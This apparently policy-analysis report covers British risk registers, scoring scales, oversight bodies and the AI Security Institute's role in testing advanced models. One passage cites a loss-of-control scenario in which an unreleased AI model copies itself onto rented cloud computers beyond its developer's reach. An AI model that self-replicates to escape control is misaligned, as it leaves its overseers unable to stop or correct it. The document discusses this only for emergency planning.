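The register's entry for an outbreak of an emerging infectious disease shows how the method works. In the scenario, an unfamiliar respiratory virus passes from animals to people in another country and causes a regional epidemic. A few infected travellers reach Britain before border controls begin. Up to 2,000 people catch the disease and up to a quarter of them die. Officials have to trace, isolate or monitor up to 200,000 contacts. There is no vaccine or effective treatment, but the virus doesn't spread easily between people, and the outbreak ends within two to six months.

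A quarter of the 2,000 people would be 500 deaths, which falls in the fourth band. The 1,500 survivors also fall in the fourth band for casualties, which runs from 400 to 2,000. The owner would score the other kinds of harm the same way. The register doesn't include those individual scores, but the overall impact is 4, or "significant". The likelihood is also 4, meaning a 5 to 25 per cent chance over five years, or roughly 1 to 6 per cent in any one year.

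This is more demanding than the pre-Covid projection of 100 deaths from a novel infectious disease, but it still assumes that containment works. According to the register, failure would lead to a large epidemic or a pandemic. Pandemics have a separate entry, which in the 2026 edition assumes that an unknown pathogen, "disease X", makes up to half the population ill. It is rated 5 for impact, and its likelihood is again 5 to 25 per cent over five years. If that chance stayed constant for a century, the probability of at least one such pandemic would be between 64 and more than 99 per cent.

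### What the scale does to extreme risks

The pandemic's score is only one point higher than the outbreak's. Half of Britain is about 35 million people, and if just one in a thousand of them died, there would be 35,000 deaths, 70 times as many as in the outbreak. The top band has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and the death of everyone in the country would fall in the same band. In 2026, that band also contained a national power cut and the failure of the water supply.

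The existing scale has five bands for deaths, and the upper limit of each lower band is about five times that of the one before. If officials continued the pattern, they would need 11 bands to cover the death of the whole British population and 14 to cover the death of all humans.

The compression matters when setting priorities. Suppose one danger has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 2,000 people in Britain in the next five years, and another has the same chance of killing all 69 million. Both would score 1 for likelihood and 5 for deaths, but the expected number of deaths (the number killed multiplied by the chance of it happening) would be 2 for the first and 69,000 for the second.

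The lowest likelihood band has a similar problem. It covers anything with a chance below 0.2 per cent in five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, so a danger expected once in 3,000 years would get the same score as one expected once in 3 million. Some very rare risks may not appear at all. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NSRA excludes risks with an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 years. Asteroids a kilometre or more across, which could cause a global catastrophe, are usually thought to strike less often than that.

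An extreme event can be left out even earlier, when the risk's owner writes the scenario. A reasonable worst case excludes "highly unlikely variations", and a pandemic that killed half of humanity would probably count as one. The scoring also mainly counts effects within Britain, wherever the event happens, so deaths abroad add little to the score unless they affect British trade, security or diplomacy.

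The 2025 register shows how these rules affect the six dangers in RAND's assessment for the US government.

| Danger | Treatment in the 2025 register |
| --- | --- |
| Severe pandemic | Scored, with catastrophic impact |
| Nuclear war | Scored only as a miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies |
| Supervolcano | No separate entry; "volcanic eruption" has moderate impact |
| Asteroid or comet impact | No entry |
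| Climate change | Chronic risk without a score; floods and heatwaves have their own entries |
| AI | Chronic risk without a score |

Only the pandemic has a score that plainly reflects a possible global catastrophe. The nuclear entry had an impact score of 4, the same as heavy snow. That suggests a scenario without a severe nuclear winter, since the resulting collapse in world harvests would surely put the impact on Britain in the top band. The classified assessment may cover nuclear war more fully, as the government acknowledges leaving some highly sensitive subjects out of the public version.

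The five-point scale is defensible for emergency response, which is the register's purpose. A response plan for human extinction would be useless, and a local planner who already expects full hospitals may gain little from extra bands above the fifth. But most global catastrophes would leave survivors who needed food and medical care, and the amounts required would depend on the size of the catastrophe. Ministers also need to know the size to decide how much to spend on prevention. They could keep the grid for responders and ask for an open-ended estimate of deaths alongside it.

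### Risks that build slowly

The short time horizons also make it easy to overlook dangers that grow over time. A danger with a 0.1 per cent chance of striking in the next five years, but a 20 per cent chance by 2050 if nothing is done, would score 1 today, even though the best time to act might be now.

Climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse, raise this difficulty. When a member of parliament asked how the government had considered them in preparing the 2025 register, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, replied that the register focuses on acute risks over the next two to five years. By that definition, the slow collapse of an ocean current wouldn't qualify, although a flood it worsened might.

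The UK government now assesses chronic risks, which gradually damage the economy, security or way of life, in a separate document. The national risk register last included them in 2020. In July 2025 the government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, the first British assessment devoted to them. It covers 26 risks under seven themes, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance, engineering biology and AI. It argues that ordinary estimates of probability and impact work less well for widespread, lasting problems. For the analysis, the government reviewed the research on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop and mapped which risks could make others worse.

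Because the analysis does not score the chronic risks, the government can discuss a danger without first having to quantify it. This also leaves the 26 risks unranked. Plant pests and AI each have an entry, and the analysis would not help a minister with money for only one to choose between them. The government plans another analysis before the end of the present Parliament, which can last until 2029, so in practice the chronic risks are reviewed less often than the acute ones.

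The accompanying advice for organisations may steer people away from extremes. It suggests choosing several chronic risks, imagining how they might combine, and following the consequences for up to 20 years. Facilitators should let people raise improbable ideas but ask about the upside if a discussion becomes very dystopian, on the grounds that the future will most likely be mixed. This is sensible for a company planning its workforce, but less suitable for finding a danger whose worst outcome has no upside.

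### AI as a chronic risk

The 2025 register listed "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among the chronic risks, though it noted that advances in AI could also have acute effects. Its examples of the risk were harmful misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, reduced economic competitiveness. The Chronic Risks Analysis then placed AI under technology and cyber security.

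In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. So the government has considered loss of control, but in a departmental register where ministers won't see it alongside a pandemic or a national power cut.

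The July 2026 edition kept the classification. It has 95 risks, up from 89. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new ones, including interference in British democracy, failures of digital systems, attacks on water and data infrastructure, disruption to the courts and damage to the gas network. Several follow recent events. For example, the entry on digital failure draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. None of the seven looks like a potential global catastrophe, which suggests that frequent revision mainly adds dangers that planners have recently seen.

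The government did take one useful step by requiring departments to show, each time they update a risk, how chronic risks such as AI could affect it. The owner of a biological attack scenario should therefore consider whether AI would help the attackers. This works when AI makes a listed danger worse, but not for loss of control, because there is no acute entry to update.

It is doubtful that loss of control is chronic at all. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Someone would have to notice, decide which agency was in charge and find the legal power to shut the computers down. That is a discrete event requiring an emergency response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. Mengesha and colleagues blame the need for a likelihood estimate, the short horizon and the minimum likelihood for the omission. (They give the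 horizon as two years, which is true only of malicious risks.)

The lack of a good likelihood figure is a weak reason to leave loss of control out of the register. The government could fairly say that any figure would be a guess, but officials could publish the scenario with a wide range or no likelihood score, and still name who is responsible for it and test the response.

### What the Resilience Action Plan changed

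The UK Government (2025) published its Resilience Action Plan in the same month as the Chronic Risks Analysis. The plan aims to keep assessing the country's resilience, help households and businesses prepare, and strengthen the public bodies that respond. The first aim matters most for the register because a risk score alone doesn't measure readiness.

A year later the Cabinet Office reported on progress in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Officials continue to update the NSRA as evidence changes instead of revising everything at once. They are also reviewing its method, partly so that one risk can have several scenarios, and will start applying the lessons in 2027. Having several scenarios could help with extreme risks if one of them can be much worse than the usual reasonable worst case. The review's published aims don't mention longer time horizons or more impact bands.

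The government has made more progress on checking preparedness. Its National Capabilities Assessment examines whether departments could cope with the planning scenarios. In 2026, for the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings for all 23 response capabilities. The assessment is internal, so outsiders can't see which capabilities were weak. The Cabinet Office has also promised independent panels to examine plans for crises that would affect the whole of society. It ran a pilot in December 2025 but had not launched the full programme when it reported in July.

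Officials have also tested the pandemic plans. Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, brought together departments, the devolved governments and local forums over three main days. Its early findings fed into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026. The best argument for the register over the American model is that British officials scored the pandemic risk, gave it an owner, rehearsed the response and changed their plans, while there is still no public sign of the annex that the US Congress ordered in 2022.

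The government also published a separate assessment of how the slow collapse of ecosystems could threaten British security, then commissioned three years of research on indicators and early warnings. If the research succeeds, officials will have indicators they can measure repeatedly. Neither the register nor the Chronic Risks Analysis provides these for most global dangers.

The plan has not given AI similar treatment. The progress report discusses AI's effects on jobs, cyberattacks, deepfakes and trust, but not loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues propose filling this gap with capability assessments, which do not require estimating how likely a scenario is. They choose varied scenarios within four kinds of AI crisis (loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks). For each scenario, they ask whether a particular government capability would apply, whether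 officials could use it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

In the pilot, responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities rated, so lacking just one could make the response fail. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber crises. These results are very tentative, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list and had at most two ratings for each. Still, the British government already runs a capabilities assessment and could add a few AI scenarios to it without waiting for agreement on how likely they are.

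### The Netherlands, Switzerland and the European Union

The Dutch government relies more on outside analysts. A network that includes the national public health institute, the research organisation TNO and the Clingendael Institute, which studies international relations, prepared the 2022 government-wide risk analysis. It scored scenarios for likelihood and for their effect on national security interests, including physical safety, the economy, the environment and social stability. British departments score the risks they own, and they may be tempted to give low scores because a high score invites questions about their plans. The Dutch arrangement reduces that temptation, but its impact scale also has five classes, the highest being "catastrophic", so it has the same problem of scale.

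Switzerland handles scale better. In its 2020 national risk analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection examined 44 hazards. It estimated most of their frequencies as once in so many years, which suits rare events better than a chance over five years. It converted different kinds of damage into Swiss francs and added them up, so one disaster could appear ten or a hundred times worse than another. A long power shortage and a pandemic ranked as the gravest risks. The office describes a considerable, a major and an extreme version of each hazard, but scores the major one. Its measure could distinguish a national disaster from a global catastrophe, but the office mostly doesn't apply it to the most extreme cases.

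The 2013 decision on the Union Civil Protection Mechanism, as amended in 2019, requires EU member states to report their risk assessments to the European Commission. Each had to send a summary of its main risks by the end of 2020 and must send another every three years. For risks that cross borders, and where appropriate for unlikely ones with a high impact, it must also describe its main prevention and preparedness measures. This cycle is shorter than the American one, and the Commission can compare the summaries to look for dangers that several countries share. But governments choose their own methods and key risks, so the reporting duty doesn't prevent them all from leaving out a risk such as volcanic winter.

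### How well registers cover global catastrophes

In a 2023 article in *Risk Analysis*, Boyd and Wilson concluded that national risk assessments omit almost all of the largest risks and seldom justify the assumptions behind their rankings. Using a demonstration set of risks, they found that their apparent importance changed with the time horizon, discount rate, choice of scenario and decision rule. Officials often make these choices without public discussion.

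Researchers have tested whether global catastrophes matter only to people who give great weight to future generations. Using simple estimates of probability and impact, they counted harm only to people alive at the time and substantially discounted later harm. The catastrophes still appeared far more important than their absence from national registers suggests.

The demonstration set was illustrative, so it can't show what share of the world's registers omit a particular danger. The results also depend on uncertain probabilities. The finding about assumptions is stronger because it relies only on arithmetic. A danger with a constant 0.1 per cent annual chance has about a 0.5 per cent chance of occurring in five years and nearly a 10 per cent chance in a century. Assessing it over a century instead of five years would raise its likelihood score on the British scale from 2 to 4, even though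 the danger itself is the same.

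## An independent body that reports to parliament

British departments assess the risks they are responsible for, write plans for them and then judge whether their own plans are good enough. Under the third design, people outside the government would make that judgement and report it to parliament. Official inquiries recommended such a body in 2021 and 2024, but the British government still hasn't created one.

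### Why departments are poor judges of their own plans

Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in British risk assessments that the health department had a national plan for SARS, a coronavirus that killed almost 800 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, asked for the plan and received only interim plans from two health agencies. In the Inquiry's first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), she was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed. The officials need not have lied; they may simply have copied the claim from one edition to the next, since no outsider was going to ask to see the plan.

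Officials also have reasons to overrate their own preparations. If they report that a plan is missing, they may embarrass a minister and then have to find the staff and money to write it. They will probably have changed jobs before a disaster reveals that a favourable report was wrong. The Welsh government's risk scores implied that it had become better at coping with a pandemic. Andrew Goodall, its most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the assessments had probably given "some inappropriate assurance".

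The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team that then coordinated emergency planning, could not correct such errors because it had no inspection role. Its director told the House of Lords committee on risk planning that its approach was "carrot rather than stick". Hallett found that the team did not know how well prepared the departments were.

A department can also assess its risks honestly and still fail to act adequately. Northern Ireland's health department warned in its 2018–19 risk register that poor planning might leave health and social care unable to respond to an emergency. The department did too little about it, and the Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources. A rule that a minister had to answer the warning in public, either by finding the money or by explaining why not, might have helped, whereas an outside inspector would have added nothing to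 the warning.

Independent experts make mistakes as well. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, compiled by outside researchers, ranked Britain second in the world overall and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic. Experts throughout the West also considered influenza the greatest pandemic danger, so an independent British office would probably have agreed with the government on that point. Its advantage would have been in checking the government's plans, because an inspector can ask for a copy of the SARS plan without special knowledge of viruses.

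### What the House of Lords committee proposed

The Lords committee examined the whole system of risk planning rather than a single disaster. In June 2021 its members gained access to the less secret of the two versions of the National Security Risk Assessment. They concluded that the government could safely publish much of it.

They also heard that departments tended to ignore risks that another department led on. Charlotte Pickles, who ran the think tank Reform, said that the Department for Education had no specific policy for a pandemic. Officials had found other weaknesses themselves in 2016, when they rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and identified problems with quarantine and protective equipment that recurred with Covid-19. After Cygnus, a larger influenza exercise that year, they concluded that British plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. One participant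 told the committee that Brexit had left little will to act on the lessons. The committee added that Parliament itself had been too passive in examining risk plans.

The committee said the register's two-year horizon at the time made rare and slow dangers look less important than they were. It also said nobody can accurately quantify the likelihood of many risks, so a grid of likelihood against impact may create false confidence. It recommended a five-year horizon with annual updates, plus a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and very serious risks. It also wanted a second grid that compared impact with vulnerability. This would help with a severe solar storm, for example, because engineers can identify which parts of the power network would fail even if nobody knows when a storm will come.

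The committee proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, commission research, keep a library of lessons from past emergencies and audit each department's preparations. A new committee of both Houses would examine the government's planning and have access to the secret assessment.

Two details of the recommendation would have weakened the office. Oliver Letwin had told the committee that such a body needed statutory powers, but the committee's recommendation did not include a statute. The committee also wanted ministers to sign off the annual reports based on the audits before Parliament debated them. If signing off meant approving the text, the ministers being audited could have softened it.

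Secrecy would make an independent auditor's work harder. Assessing terrorist and state threats requires intelligence that most outsiders can't see, and an office that covered AI might also need AISI's unpublished test results. Members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already read secret material and publish reports with sensitive passages removed. An office could follow this model by having a few staff with security clearance, though it would need them less for natural hazards.

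In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers agreed with the principle of stronger assurance but postponed a decision on the office until the Covid-19 Inquiry and a review of crisis capabilities had finished. They warned that a new body might unintentionally reduce the accountability of the people "most responsible for managing risk".

Auditing need not make ministers less responsible for managing risks. The National Audit Office examines public spending and reports to Parliament, yet ministers remain responsible for their budgets. The risk is greater if the office also sets standards, because a department that met a bad standard could blame the office for the result. It would be safer for ministers to set and publish the standards, and for the office to report on whether departments had met them.

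The committee had some influence. The government accepted the longer horizon for non-malicious risks, and the register now uses it. It also accepted a yearly parliamentary debate, though ministers later introduced an annual statement to Parliament instead. In 2022 the government said it had agreed to use several scenarios for some risks, but in July 2026 the Cabinet Office was still reviewing its method, partly to make this change. The committee no longer existed by the time the government replied, so it could not ask about the delay each year, as a permanent office could have.

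### What the Covid-19 Inquiry found

Hallett's first criticism of British risk assessment is that it relied on one scenario. The government planned for two kinds of outbreak, and the classified assessments show how different the two kinds were.

| Year of assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
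| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The public register's projection of 100 deaths, published in 2017, was even lower than the figure officials had in the 2016 assessment. Lord Arbuthnot, who had chaired the Lords committee, put Britain's Covid-19 deaths at 211,000 in a January 2023 debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament (2023). That is about a thousand times the deaths in the 2019 scenario for a new disease. Britain was unprepared for Covid-19 even though its influenza scenario had four times as many deaths.

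The health department had based its scenario for new diseases entirely on SARS, which did not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. Planners concluded that only influenza could produce casualties on a huge scale. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, planned for a few hundred cases of other serious infections. Nobody prepared to test and trace contacts on a national scale. The planners had the wrong kind of disease in mind, so a higher estimate in the register would not have fixed this.

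Hallett identified four other flaws. Planners concentrated on coping with illness and death instead of stopping the disease from spreading. They paid too little attention to knock-on effects, including those of the response itself, and to long-term risks for vulnerable people. They also failed to connect the assessment to a strategy, so the high rating for a pandemic did not lead them to ask what equipment and staff the country would need.

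Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. Two others, including the head of the UK Health Security Agency, rejected that explanation. Hallett accepted it in part and gave an example of how an outsider can help. During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, arguing that this would save more lives. Hunt, who had no medical training, refused. Officials then wrote new rules for making such decisions.

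She recommended that all four UK governments bring in red teams, groups of outsiders who try to find faults in a plan. She also recommended that the governments report to their legislatures at least every three years, saying which recommendations they had accepted or rejected and when they would carry out the accepted ones.

In her statement on the publication of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, Hallett described a new independent statutory body as the most important of her ten recommendations. It would cover "whole-system civil emergencies", meaning those that affect most of government and society at once. It would advise the UK's four governments, assess how well prepared they were and recommend what they needed. It would also consult charities and public health directors about protecting vulnerable people. Hallett wanted a temporary version within 12 months, before Parliament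 passed the necessary law.

A global catastrophe would clearly count as a whole-system emergency. But because an inquiry into Covid-19 designed the body, its staff might well spend most of their time on pandemics unless the law required them to examine other risks too, such as a volcanic winter.

### The objection that Britain has enough bodies already

In a Lords debate on the Inquiry in January 2025, one speaker called the recommendation "the wrong answer" (Parallel Parliament, *Covid-19 Inquiry Debate*, 2025). The speaker argued that another arm's-length body would complicate a crowded system, and that one organisation could not be adviser, regulator, strategist and watchdog without losing focus. The speaker preferred a body that only checked the government's preparations.

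The objection to mixed roles is a good one, because a body that helped design a pandemic plan and then assessed it would be judging its own work, which is the fault Hallett wanted to cure. Its advice would also overlap with that of existing scientific committees. But its assessments wouldn't duplicate existing work, because Hallett found that no authority inside or outside government was responsible for checking whether departments and local services were ready. A small inspectorate would fill that gap without giving ministers another source of strategy.

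In its January 2025 reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government accepted that independent strategic advice and assessment were "essential", but said that it would always be responsible for policy and spending and needed more time to find the right arrangement. In the meantime, it would create eight standing expert groups, each with an independent chair, to challenge the risk assessment. In *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, an article in a civil service magazine, Markson (2025) wrote that ministers had "swerved" the new body.

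Hallett raised the statutory body again in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), sent in April, and asked for specific action to strengthen the Cabinet Office's leadership. Her 12-month deadline passed that July. As of October 2026, there is no public sign of the temporary body or of a bill to create the permanent one.

The expert panels that the Cabinet Office piloted in December 2025 are probably the nearest substitute, since they are meant to examine plans as well as risk scores. They could be useful, but ministers can end them without a vote in Parliament, and they don't give Parliament a regular independent report that the government must answer. In response to the Inquiry's second report, the government promised to track its commitments on a public dashboard. That makes delays easier to see, but the government is still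 reporting on itself.

Ministers have twice used a future review to postpone the same decision. In 2022 they said they would wait for the Inquiry, and when Hallett recommended a similar body, they said they needed more time. They answered both reports within about six months, but the problem was that they could do so without accepting or rejecting the proposal.

### Commissioners and parliamentary committees in other countries

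Boyd and Wilson's proposed commissioner for extreme risks in New Zealand would deal more directly with global catastrophe than either British proposal. No New Zealand government appears to have adopted the idea, so the proposed office has no legal powers and there is no direct evidence of its effect. The country does have a Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, whom the Governor-General appoints on parliament's recommendation. Under the Environment Act 1986, this commissioner can investigate public authorities, demand information and report to parliament, but cannot order anyone to follow the advice.

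In one of those reports, published in 2017, the commissioner, Jan Wright, recommended a climate law modelled on Britain's. Parliament passed one in 2019 and created an independent Climate Change Commission. Wright's report was not the only reason, since other people had campaigned for the law and an election had changed the government. A commissioner for extreme risks could use the same powers to ask a ministry for its plan to feed the country during a nuclear winter, and tell parliament if it had none.

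Finland gives the task to a committee of seventeen members of parliament, the Committee for the Future, which parliament created in 1993 and made permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee prepares parliament's reply. The committee also studies subjects of its own choosing, including new technologies. It rarely handles bills and has no power to inspect emergency plans.

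The committee's effect is hard to trace. The committee ensures that each government writes about the long term and that some politicians study it. A member who later becomes a minister may take that knowledge into office, but it would be difficult to prove that this changed a particular decision. Finland's unusually large emergency stockpiles are not evidence that the committee works, because another body, the National Emergency Supply Agency, is responsible for them.

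Wales has a stronger law. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, a Future Generations Commissioner can review how public bodies take account of the long-term effects of their decisions. If the commissioner makes a recommendation after a review, the public body must take all reasonable steps to follow it unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the aim. The public body must also publish its response. The Welsh Government appoints and funds the commissioner, so the office is less independent than New Zealand's.

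The best-known evidence of the commissioner's influence is the cancellation of a planned motorway around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed the road, and the First Minister cancelled it in 2019 even though a planning inspector had supported it. He cited the cost and the damage to the environment. Howe probably strengthened the case against the road, but nobody can say whether he would have built it without her opposition.

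The commissioner's record on catastrophic risk is less encouraging. Howe took office in 2016, but Hallett found that the Welsh Government's corporate risk register for 2019 did not specifically consider pandemic influenza, and that Wales still had no national risk register in June 2024. Preparing for disasters was a small part of the commissioner's remit, which ran from public health to culture. A commissioner with general duties to future generations may therefore do little about extreme risks unless the law names them.

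### The duty to respond and the UK Climate Change Committee

The UK Climate Change Committee works under the clearest British example of a duty to respond. Parliament created this group of independent experts in the Climate Change Act 2008 to advise on cutting greenhouse gas emissions and preparing for a warmer climate. The process follows a fixed calendar:

1. By 30 June each year, the committee reports to Parliament and the devolved legislatures on progress towards the legal limits on emissions. Every second year it also assesses preparations for the effects of climate change.
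2. By 15 October, the responsible minister must give Parliament a response to the points in the report.
3. The following June, the committee can say whether the government did what it promised.

Carbon budgets, the legal limits on emissions over five years, have a separate rule. The committee recommends a level, and ministers must take the advice into account. If they set a different level, they must publish their reasons.

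Ministers can reject the committee's advice. In 2019 they accepted its recommendation to reach net zero emissions by 2050, but rejected its advice to rule out paying for emissions cuts abroad to meet the target. Courts will not make ministers follow the committee's advice merely because it is good, but they can enforce the government's duties under the Act. In 2022 the High Court ordered ministers to publish a fuller account of how they would meet the carbon budgets.

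The committee's advice on emissions seems to have had a good deal of influence, since governments of different parties set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level it recommended. Preparation for floods and heat has gone much less well, and in April 2025 the committee called it inadequate, after more than a decade of reports and compulsory replies. Cost can't fully explain the poor preparation, because research cited by the Lords committee found that some of these measures return ten times what they cost.

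A likely reason for the difference is that a carbon budget is a single number. If ministers choose a weaker one, everyone can see the gap and ask about it. If the committee tells them to improve flood planning, they can agree, publish a strategy and change very little. Emissions are also easier to track from year to year than the country's readiness for a disaster.

Preparing for a global catastrophe is much more like preparing for floods than like setting a carbon budget, so an independent body would have to give unusually specific advice. For example, it could recommend enough laboratories to run 200,000 tests a day within six weeks of identifying a new virus, rather than just asking for better pandemic testing. Ministers could accept that figure, reject it or choose a lower one, and inspectors could later check whether the laboratories existed.

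The law would also have to require ministers to make a decision. The Climate Change Act requires only a response, and a promise to consider the matter further may be enough. The American 2022 Act doesn't require even a response. A better rule would combine the British deadline with the Welsh choices, giving ministers 15 weeks to accept each recommendation, reject it with reasons or commit to an alternative. They could still refuse to spend the money, but Parliament would know who had refused and why.

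## A separate government body for advanced AI

British ministers have spent five years deciding whether to create an independent body for national emergencies, but they moved much faster on AI. In 2023 the government took about four months to build a team that could test new AI models, and it made the team permanent that November, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Ministers could act quickly partly because they did not wait for an Act of Parliament. The team, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025, still has no statutory powers.

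### The case for a specialist office

The ten-year American cycle is too slow for AI because the leading developers release new models every few months. Several generations of models can appear even between editions of the British risk register.

Release dates are also a poor guide to what AI can already do. In a November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, summarised by the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI warned that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some. An office that worked only from public information would learn about such models late or not at all, so a government that wants early warning needs people who can examine models while they are still private.

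Testing advanced AI models takes unusual skills. A tester might ask an unreleased model to break into a simulated company network, with the developer's safety filters switched off, to learn what a criminal could do if the filters failed. If the model can't break in, the tester has to work out whether it lacked the ability or was stopped by something trivial, such as a badly configured tool. An emergency planning office with one AI specialist among its experts on floods and power cuts couldn't do this for every important model. Developers would also have little reason to trust such an office with an unreleased model, which is a valuable trade secret.

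The AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown that a government can recruit the right staff. It describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that AISI attracts leading researchers although it pays less than AI companies do, and that its tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. The vulnerability figure comes from the annual report of AISI's parent department, so it is self-reported by the government.

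The best reason for a specialist office may be that no other department is an obvious choice to handle a loss of control over AI. A health department would lead the response to an engineered virus, whether or not AI had helped to design it. No existing department has experience with an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's reach, and Mengesha and colleagues found existing institutions less ready for this than for biological or cyber crises.

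### The case for assessing AI with other dangers

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, is among those who would keep AI inside a general assessment. It argues that AI mainly changes how fast existing risks develop and how they interact. If a terrorist used AI to make a virus, the virus would cause the deaths, and biologists would be the best judges of whether the AI's instructions worked. If AI left leaders less time to decide whether a missile warning was genuine, experts on nuclear command would be needed to judge how much the danger had grown.

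Separate offices could also count the same risk twice or miss it altogether. Suppose the chance of an engineered pandemic in the next decade is 1 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it. A pandemic office would report 3 per cent, and an AI office might report the extra 2 points as a risk from AI. A minister who added the two figures would get 5 per cent. If each office left the overlap to the other, the pandemic office would report 1 per cent and the AI office would report nothing.

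A recent British case supports the federation's view. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the attackers seemed to have used AI tools. According to the 10 Downing Street press release *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, he ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He would probably have done much the same after a serious attack without AI.

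The federation's argument is strong for misuse, where AI helps someone do a familiar kind of harm. It is weaker for loss of control, because the AI system itself would be the source of the danger. Even then, emergency managers would know more than AI researchers about keeping hospitals open while networks failed.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. Finding out what a model can do requires specialists with access to it, while estimating how many people might die and how the country would cope requires the experts in an all-hazards office. A government can have both, as long as the specialists' findings reach the people who compare the risks. The federation's objection would still apply to a specialist office that reported only to AI ministers.

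### AISI's mandate and its place in government

In 2023 the government asked AISI to test advanced models before and after release, and to explore every kind of risk from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Ministers narrowed this mandate in February 2025, when they renamed the institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said its work would not change, although the original mandate had included bias.

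Loss of control was not among the main examples of risks given in 2025, but it was the main subject of AISI's letter to the Prime Minister the following year, so AISI evidently still treats it as part of its job. However, ministers changed AISI's mandate with a speech and a press release, and a later minister could remove loss of control from it in the same way.

AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. It already had a link to the Prime Minister's office because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had also become the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She split her time between the two jobs, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025).

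Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and soon moved AI policy to the centre of government. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, published on 24 July, announced an AI Taskforce to direct the national AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports directly to the Prime Minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet. The Taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new organisation that also contains 10 Downing Street and the core functions of the Cabinet Office. This office also took over responsibility for AISI.

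The move probably makes AISI more useful to an all-hazards assessment. The Cabinet Office coordinates the National Security Risk Assessment, so the people who test models should now find it easier to work with those who compile the national list of risks. AISI can also get an urgent warning to the Prime Minister more easily than it could from a science department.

The disadvantage is that AISI now sits beside a Taskforce whose purpose is to get more out of AI. If AISI found that a popular model was unsafe, the finding could embarrass colleagues who were installing that model in hospitals. The July announcement did not guarantee that AISI could publish findings against ministers' wishes, nor did it give AISI a protected budget or its director a fixed term.

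### What AISI can and cannot demand

AISI can ask a company for early access to a model, a version without safety filters, or an account of an accident. The company can refuse or set its own terms. If AISI finds a serious fault, it can urge the company to fix it, but it can't delay the release or order a recall.

In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, gave Parliament the government's reason for this arrangement. He said the great majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, with AISI supplying evidence for government decisions. Under that policy, a financial regulator would deal with an AI system that gave bad investment advice. The policy works less well for a model that could cause harm before anyone put it to a regulated use. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*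 that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a dangerous release.

Voluntary cooperation has some advantages. Developers may speak more frankly to scientists who can't fine them, and AISI could begin testing without waiting years for legislation. But the arrangement works only while companies want to cooperate and their own governments allow it.

### The model that AISI did not receive

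In early September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quotes Burnham agreeing that AI posed risks to national security. The Cabinet Office said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release the previous week.

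Anthropic said the withheld model, Claude Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month that AISI lacked access, but said it still saw some of the world's most capable models early.
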